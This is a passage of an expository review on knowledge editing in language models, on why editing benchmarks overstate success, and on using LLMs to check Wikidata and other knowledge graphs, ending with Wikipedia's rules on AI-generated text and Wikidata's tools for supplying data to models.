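| Missing fact added | May already be right | None if the model knows the fact |
| Correction | Wrong if it repeats the old error | Replace the old value |
| Vandalism | May still be right | None |

Anyone can edit Wikidata, so a snapshot can contain a false value that someone entered as a joke. WikiBigEdit's program would treat that value as an update. If another editor restored the true value before the next snapshot, the program would record a second update, and a model that had been right all along would seem to need two edits. WikiBigEdit's filters check the form of the triples and questions but not whether the new values are true, so they can also miss ordinary errors, which Li's audit found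 to be common in questions about obscure subjects.

Only 10,409 of the questions (about 2%) have a date that could help separate new events from other changes, so it is unknown how much of WikiBigEdit consists of corrections or vandalism. Vandalism is probably rare among half a million changes, while additions of old facts seem to be common.

When a new event changes a fact, it is also unclear whether the model's old answer should count as an error. A model trained on text from 2013 would be right to name Michael Bloomberg as mayor of New York City in that year, but its answer would be marked wrong if the question gave no date. After a good edit, the model should name Bill de Blasio for 2014 and still name Bloomberg for 2013. CounterFact cannot test this because each of its edits is meant to replace the old value completely.

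### Editing compared with retrieval and further training

Thede and colleagues applied the changes in order and compared three approaches. The first was knowledge editing, including ROME, MEMIT (a successor to ROME that can change many facts at once) and WISE (which keeps edits in separate copies of some parameters). The second was continued fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The third was retrieval, which stores the new questions and answers outside the model and adds the two closest matches to each prompt.

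| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| ROME and MEMIT | Accuracy collapsed within the first few hundred changes |
| WISE | Accuracy declined over the first 10,000 changes to about the level before editing |
| Continued fine-tuning | Worked well for about 100,000 changes, then fell to the original level or below |
| Continued fine-tuning with merging | Better than plain fine-tuning after about 100,000 changes, with little forgetting |
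| Retrieval | Almost perfect on the stored questions, 78.6% on reworded ones and 66.2% on those in the style of a character |

Merging here means blending the newly trained parameters with the earlier ones after each period, which reduces forgetting. Retrieval did best overall and at most doubled the time needed to answer. But its near-perfect score is easy to get, because the test reuses the questions the program has stored. The scores on reworded questions are a better guide, and they fell for questions from earlier periods as the store grew.

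Retrieval hardly helped with two-step questions. The question about podcasts does not mention the iPod, so a search is unlikely to find the fact about its manufacturer. The program found both facts for only 10% of such questions, and even then the models rarely combined them. Retrieval is a good way to keep answers up to date, but it leaves the model's parametric knowledge unchanged, so it does not show that this knowledge can be edited.

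Thede and colleagues conclude that current editing methods are unsuitable for long sequences of changes. Their evidence is strong for ROME and MEMIT, which failed long before the end of the first period, but weaker for editing in general, because methods designed for long sequences have improved since the study.

### How tests overstated success

Before WikiBigEdit, papers often reported that more than 95% of edits succeeded. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that much of this success came from how researchers tested the edits. They made a new test, QAEdit, from three well-known question sets and used editing to correct answers a model had got wrong. When they checked the results as they would for any other question-answering system, six methods corrected an average of only 38.5% of a Llama 2 model's errors.

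The new questions were not the main reason. On CounterFact, average reliability across three models was 96.5% with the usual editing test and 55.7% with the more realistic one. To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above:

| Procedure | ROME | Fine-tuning | WISE |
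|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 100.0% | 90.8% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| An LLM judge replaces word matching | 78.3% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

The third row removes "teacher forcing", in which the program supplies the correct earlier words of an answer before the model predicts the next one. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the program supplies "Wilhelm Conrad" before the model predicts "Röntgen", even if the model would have begun with another name. The model's early mistakes therefore don't affect its later predictions.

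The last row removes a second advantage. The usual test cuts off the response once it is as long as the right answer, which hides anything that follows. Edited models often kept writing. One correctly answered "April 1st" but then contradicted itself by adding that the day "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another repeated Röntgen's name over and over, which still tells the user who won the prize, so some of the final drop may reflect bad writing more than missing knowledge. But the scores had already fallen by 20 points or more before this step, so bad writing cannot explain the whole decline.

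Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row. Average reliability fell to 9.3%. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5%, and the other methods averaged about 3%. But fine-tuning badly damaged other knowledge, with locality between 0.4% and 20.4%. GRACE left unrelated answers untouched, but models edited with it stated only about 2% of the new facts.

The choice of scoring method can even change which editor looks best. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, applied three methods to the same edits of GPT-J on CounterFact, making 16 edits at a time:

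| Scoring method | MEMIT | New facts in the prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New object more probable than the old one | 86.6% | 79.4% | 68.8% |
| Each token of the answer ranked first | 31.2% | 39.1% | 35.6% |
| Answer appears in the generated text | 46.2% | 51.1% | 44.2% |

MEMIT ranks highest under CounterFact's own method, the first of the three, and lowest under the second. The third method, used by RippleEdits, can count a response as correct when the expected answer appears in an unrelated statement. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote about the Italian parliament and later added that De Gasperi was born in Rome, so the program counted the response as correct. Pohl and colleagues found more of these false matches in longer responses.

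By this third method, GPT-J scored higher on RippleEdits without any edits (54.3%) than with any of the four editors tested. Many of the questions are about facts that the edit should not change, so an unedited model can answer them correctly. A single average for RippleEdits is therefore hard to interpret without the unedited model's score.

### UltraEdit and the work of 2026

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, responded to the problem of long sequences with a faster method. Like ROME, it calculates the change to a matrix directly instead of training the model step by step:

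Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV

Each row of H is the model's internal vector for one edit, and each row of V is the change that would make the desired answer more likely. The identity matrix I keeps the overall change Δ small. The typical size of these numbers drifts as edits accumulate, so the program rescales them using running averages. In a test with 20,000 edits, reliability was 84.5% when the program continually updated the averages and 1.1% when it did not.

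The table shows results on WikiBigEdit for Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit and RLEdit are other recent methods designed for many edits.

| Method | Edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 17,000 | 63.2% | 54.7% | 20.2% | 0.01% |
| RLEdit | 17,000 | 75.4% | 70.0% | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| UltraEdit | 17,000 | 79.6% | 73.5% | 48.5% | 35.6% |
| UltraEdit | 500,000 | 69.0% | 63.6% | 52.3% | not given |

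UltraEdit clearly avoids the collapse that Thede and colleagues saw with ROME and MEMIT. Gu and colleagues also made 2 million edits with facts from Wikidata and report a reliability of 83.5% for the same model. UltraEdit's performance in ordinary use is less certain. Gu and colleagues followed the AlphaEdit paper's testing procedure, and *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) appears to list that paper among those that use teacher forcing, so the scores are probably too high. They also used an LLM judge, as Yang and colleagues recommend, and report that UltraEdit still did better than the other methods. Because of the cost, they did this only for an older, smaller set of questions, not for WikiBigEdit or the 2 million edits.

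Some newer studies have adopted the stricter procedure. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tests sequences of 1, 10 and 100 edits and has the models generate their answers without any help from the correct answer. In a check of 250 cases, its automatic verdicts agreed with human ones 96% of the time.

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* raises the problem that all the usual tests examine only the text a model produces, so even better scoring cannot show whether an edit has replaced the old fact inside the network or only masks it. Masking is a serious possibility, given Hase and colleagues' explanation of why edits work at so many layers. A model could output that Pierre Curie worked in medicine while the parameters that once made it answer "physics" are still there.

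## FactCheck, language models as checkers of knowledge bases

Besides being tested against a knowledge base, as in the sections above, a language model can be used to check one. This could help editors, since Wikidata has far more statements than people can check by hand. The model receives a triple that is already in the knowledge base and classifies it as true or false, rather than supplying a missing fact.

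Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, test models on this task with FactCheck, a set of 13,530 facts. None of them come from Wikidata:

| Source | Facts | Properties | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 2,800 | 10 | 54% |
| YAGO | 1,386 | 16 | 99% |
| DBpedia | 9,344 | 1,092 | 85% |

FactBench's true facts come from DBpedia and Freebase, an older knowledge base, and its false facts are altered versions of these. The other two sets contain real entries sampled from DBpedia and YAGO, another large knowledge base. People labelled these entries as right or wrong.

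### Own knowledge, retrieval and voting

In the simplest condition, a model checks a fact using only its parametric knowledge. Some prompts add a fixed answer format and a few solved examples.

With retrieval, the model also receives passages from the web. Knowledge bases store facts in their own notation, such as "isMarriedTo" and "Alexander_III_of_Russia", which works poorly as a search query. Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, therefore rewrites each triple as an ordinary sentence and generates up to ten questions about it. A program submits the sentence and the three closest questions to Google, collects up to 100 pages for each, and keeps the ten most relevant. It excludes the knowledge base's own sources, such as Wikipedia for DBpedia facts, so that facts are not checked against the sources they came from.

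With voting, four open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) each give a verdict, and at least three must agree. If they split two against two, another model decides.

Shami and colleagues calculate F1 separately for true and false statements. For false statements, precision is the share of rejected statements that really are false, and coverage is the share of false statements that the model rejects. The table gives some of the results when GPT-4o mini breaks tied votes. The last row is calculated for a program that accepts every statement.

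| Checker | FactBench, true | FactBench, false | DBpedia, true | DBpedia, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, simple prompt | 75% | 74% | 85% | 36% |
| Gemma 2, prompt with examples | 79% | 76% | 85% | 35% |
| Gemma 2, retrieval | 91% | 89% | 79% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini, simple prompt | 52% | 72% | 56% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini, retrieval | 91% | 90% | 75% | 37% |
| Vote, simple prompt | 69% | 75% | 78% | 37% |
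| Vote, prompt with examples | 80% | 79% | 81% | 38% |
| Vote, retrieval | 91% | 89% | 80% | 39% |
| Accepting everything | 70% | 0% | 92% | 0% |

Retrieval helped every model on FactBench but brought uneven gains on DBpedia, where Gemma 2 got worse at confirming true statements. Shami and colleagues suggest that DBpedia's many different properties make it harder to find relevant pages. DBpedia's false statements may also be harder to spot because they are real mistakes, whereas FactBench's are artificial, like the corrupted triples used to test BeQu's judge. The DBpedia facts also date from 2015, so a newer web page can contradict a statement that was true when the sample was taken.

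A verdict took at most 0.9 seconds without retrieval and between 1.6 and 2.9 seconds with it, not counting about six minutes per fact to collect the pages in advance. At two seconds per assertion, a single computer would need about a century to check Wikidata's 1.62 billion assertions.

### Why rare errors are hard to find

On YAGO, no model scored above 3% on false statements in any condition. Shami and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to accept statements. But with the simple prompt, GPT-4o mini scored only 48% on the true statements, which means it rejected about two-thirds of them, and it still scored 2% on the false ones.

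The main reason is that YAGO has so few errors, only about 14 in the whole sample. With retrieval, Gemma 2 scored 92% on the true statements, which implies that it rejected about 190 of them. Even if it had also caught all 14 errors, only about 7% of its rejections would have been correct:

14 / (14 + 190) ≈ 7%

The models in FactCheck date from 2024 and are small, so current models should do better. But a checker that wrongly rejected only 1% of YAGO's true statements would still produce about 14 false alarms, as many as there are real errors. The more accurate a knowledge base is, the more time its editors would spend on false alarms.

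### What agreement among models is worth

Voting made the results steadier but often did no better than the best single model. If models made mistakes independently, voting should help much more. With retrieval, the four models were wrong about roughly 28% to 38% of the DBpedia statements. Four independent models that were each right 70% of the time would split two against two on

6 × 0.7² × 0.3² ≈ 26%

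of the statements. The actual figure was 9%, so the models tended to be right or wrong together. One reason is that some facts are harder for every model, and another is that all four read passages from the same pages. Shami and colleagues also conclude that the open models share much of their knowledge and many of their errors. Four matching verdicts are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent witnesses would be.

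### Verdicts that come with a passage

Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, try to exclude the model's own knowledge. Their prompt contains a triple and a passage from a document, and the model has to choose one of three answers: the passage directly proves the triple, gives some indication that it is true, or does not support it. Only direct proof counts as confirmation. The program saves the passage and its source with the verdict, so an editor can check both.

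The first use case is about Václav Havel, the Czech writer and president. A SPARQL query found 53 statements about him that lacked a reference although Wikidata requires one for the property. One was that Havel had received the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize. A program searched Google for the triple, excluded results containing "Wikipedia", and gave the remaining pages to Llama 3 70B one paragraph at a time. The model found support for the statement on two pages that announced later winners and mentioned Havel. The whole check took about 15 seconds.

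Adam and Kliegr compared this method with asking the same model directly, using another of Havel's awards, the Concordia Prize. The model wrongly rejected the statement that he had received it when given no passage, but accepted it when given one that listed the prize. The method can thus confirm facts that the model gets wrong without a passage, which makes it more suitable for the long tail than asking the model directly.

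The second use case checks five statements about bioluminescence, the production of light by living things. The program looks for a relevant paragraph in the Wikipedia article, follows its citations to the original sources, and has GPT-4 check the statement against those. This took almost 25 minutes. In one report, GPT-4 accepted that bioluminescence differs from phosphorescence, even though it noted that the passage did not mention phosphorescence. It had relied on its own knowledge, which the method is meant to prevent, but anyone can see this by reading the saved passage.

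Adam and Kliegr measured accuracy on 3,438 statements about genes, diseases and chemicals, not on Wikidata. They paired the statements, half of which had been made false by replacing the object, with summaries of research papers. Of the statements that Llama 3 confirmed, 88% were true (precision), but it confirmed only 44% of the true statements (coverage). For most of the wrongly confirmed statements, the text supported only one part of the triple. Llama 3 did not confirm some true statements because the text used a slightly different name for the subject.

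The precision would probably be higher in a knowledge base with fewer errors. Llama 3 confirmed about 6% of the false statements in the test. If only 5% of a knowledge base were false and the model confirmed true and false statements at the same rates as in the test, more than 99% of the confirmed statements would be true. But about 92% of the unconfirmed statements would also be true, so a missing confirmation would be only weak evidence that a statement is false. The method is therefore better at finding references for true statements than at detecting false ones.

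### When the model and Wikidata share an error

Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) describes models such as ChatGPT as trained largely on data from Wikipedia. Many Wikidata statements also come from Wikipedia, and other websites repeat its contents. If a model agrees with Wikidata, both may be repeating the same source.

Suppose a museum opened in 1923, but its Wikipedia article gives 1932. An editor copies the wrong year into Wikidata, and several travel websites copy it too. A model trained on these pages learns that the museum opened in 1932. When a program uses the model to check the Wikidata statement, the model outputs "true". Three other models trained on the same pages would probably give the same answer, and the error would pass unnoticed.

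How much agreement is worth depends on how often the checker accepts false statements. If e is the share of statements that are wrong, the share of errors left among the accepted statements is

e × f / (e × f + (1 − e) × t)

where t is the share of true statements that the checker accepts and f is the share of false ones. In this invented example, 5% of the statements are wrong:

| Checker | True statements accepted (t) | False statements accepted (f) | Errors left among accepted statements |
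|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of Wikipedia | 90% | 20% | 1.2% |
| Has learned the same errors | 90% | 90% | 5.0% |

The independent checker removes most of the errors. The other checker accepts true and false statements equally often, so its approval provides no information. Real models are somewhere between these extremes. FactCheck does not show where, because its results do not distinguish errors that DBpedia copied from Wikipedia, which a model may also have learned, from errors introduced when a program extracted the facts.

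Disagreement can be more useful than agreement. If a model outputs 1923 although most websites give 1932, it may have learned the right year from a better source. The model may also be wrong, as FactCheck's many false alarms show, so an editor still has to look for evidence.

Circularity also affects knowledge tests that use Wikidata as the answer key, because a model that has learned the same wrong year as Wikidata gets credit for it. This inflates the score if people read it as the share of the model's answers that are true. It is less of a problem if the aim is to find out what the model absorbed from its training data, because a model that answers 1932 has stored what the pages contain.

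### Outside sources and copies

An outside source can avoid the circularity. A newspaper report from 1923 about the museum's opening cannot have copied the year from Wikipedia, so if a program finds it, the editor has good evidence against 1932. This is a strong argument for methods that attach a passage to each verdict, since a verdict from a model's own knowledge gives the editor no source to inspect.

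But an outside source is independent only if it did not copy from Wikipedia or Wikidata. In the museum example, a search that excludes Wikipedia could still return the travel websites, and the checker would correctly report that they support 1932. FactCheck's filter has the same limitation, because it removes the original source but not necessarily pages that repeat it.

Adam and Kliegr's check of the Concordia Prize may be a real case of circular checking. The passage came from Havel's birth chart on an astrology website. Among the awards, it lists "participant in the resistance and resistance against communism", which reads more like a database label than an astrologer's wording. If the site took its list from Wikidata, the check used Wikidata to confirm Wikidata. Havel may still have received the prize, but the page would be no evidence of it.

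Following Wikipedia's own citations, as in the bioluminescence example, reduces this risk because editors are supposed to base articles on those sources. A source older than the Wikipedia article is safer still. Kranen warns in *Why every Wikimedian should be a toolmaker* that such sources may become harder to find if machine-written pages fill the web.

### Rules for machine-written text

In early 2026, editors of the German and English Wikipedias decided against text written by language models. In the German vote in February, 208 people supported a complete ban on text generated or edited by language models, and 108 opposed it. Wikimedia Deutschland reports that editors may still use AI tools to detect errors, and may use machine translation if they check the text and references carefully. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the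 English Wikipedia's guideline bars model-generated content from new and existing articles but lets editors use models to suggest improvements to their own writing.

Both rules apply to Wikipedia articles, not to Wikidata statements. Wikidata has long accepted edits by automated programs, so a ban on all machine edits would not suit it. A program that copies opening years from a museum register can cite the register, but a model that produces a year from its parameters has no source to cite. A wrong year also looks the same whoever entered it, whereas a model-written article may be recognizable by its style or its invented references.

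Wikimedia Deutschland is concerned that models will produce errors, editors will add them to Wikipedia articles, and later models will train on those articles. It calls this a "spiral of distorted knowledge". The same could happen with Wikidata if editors accepted unsourced statements from models.

### Supplying Wikidata to language models

Wikimedia Deutschland, which oversees Wikidata, also wants models to use its data directly. Its Wikidata Embedding Project turns entries into vectors so that programs can search them by meaning instead of exact wording. The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025) reports that 30 million entries had been converted, about a quarter of Wikidata at the time. The project also supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools and databases. Saadé (2025), who manages the project,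 presented an MCP server that lets a model look up items and properties and run SPARQL queries, partly to stop the model from inventing identifiers.

Wikimedia Czech Republic's *WQ42* describes a tool of the same name that makes a language model answer only from Wikidata, with links to the items it used. If someone corrects an item, the tool's answers change immediately. But the model cannot answer even easy questions if Wikidata lacks the facts.

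These tools can make answers more current and easier to trace, but they also pass on Wikidata's errors. Wikimedia Deutschland describes the data as verified, but when Ann-Marie (2025), in *Lydia Pintscher, portfolio lead, Wikidata*, asked how Wikidata ensures that everything is correct, Pintscher replied, "We don't and we can't". Pintscher pointed instead to the public record of every edit and to automatic checks that can catch, for example, a person born after their death. Such checks would not catch the museum's wrong year, because 1932 is a possible date. A model connected to Wikidata would repeat the error, but a user who followed the link could see where it came from and correct it. If someone publishes the answer without the link, a later search may return that page as an outside source for 1932.
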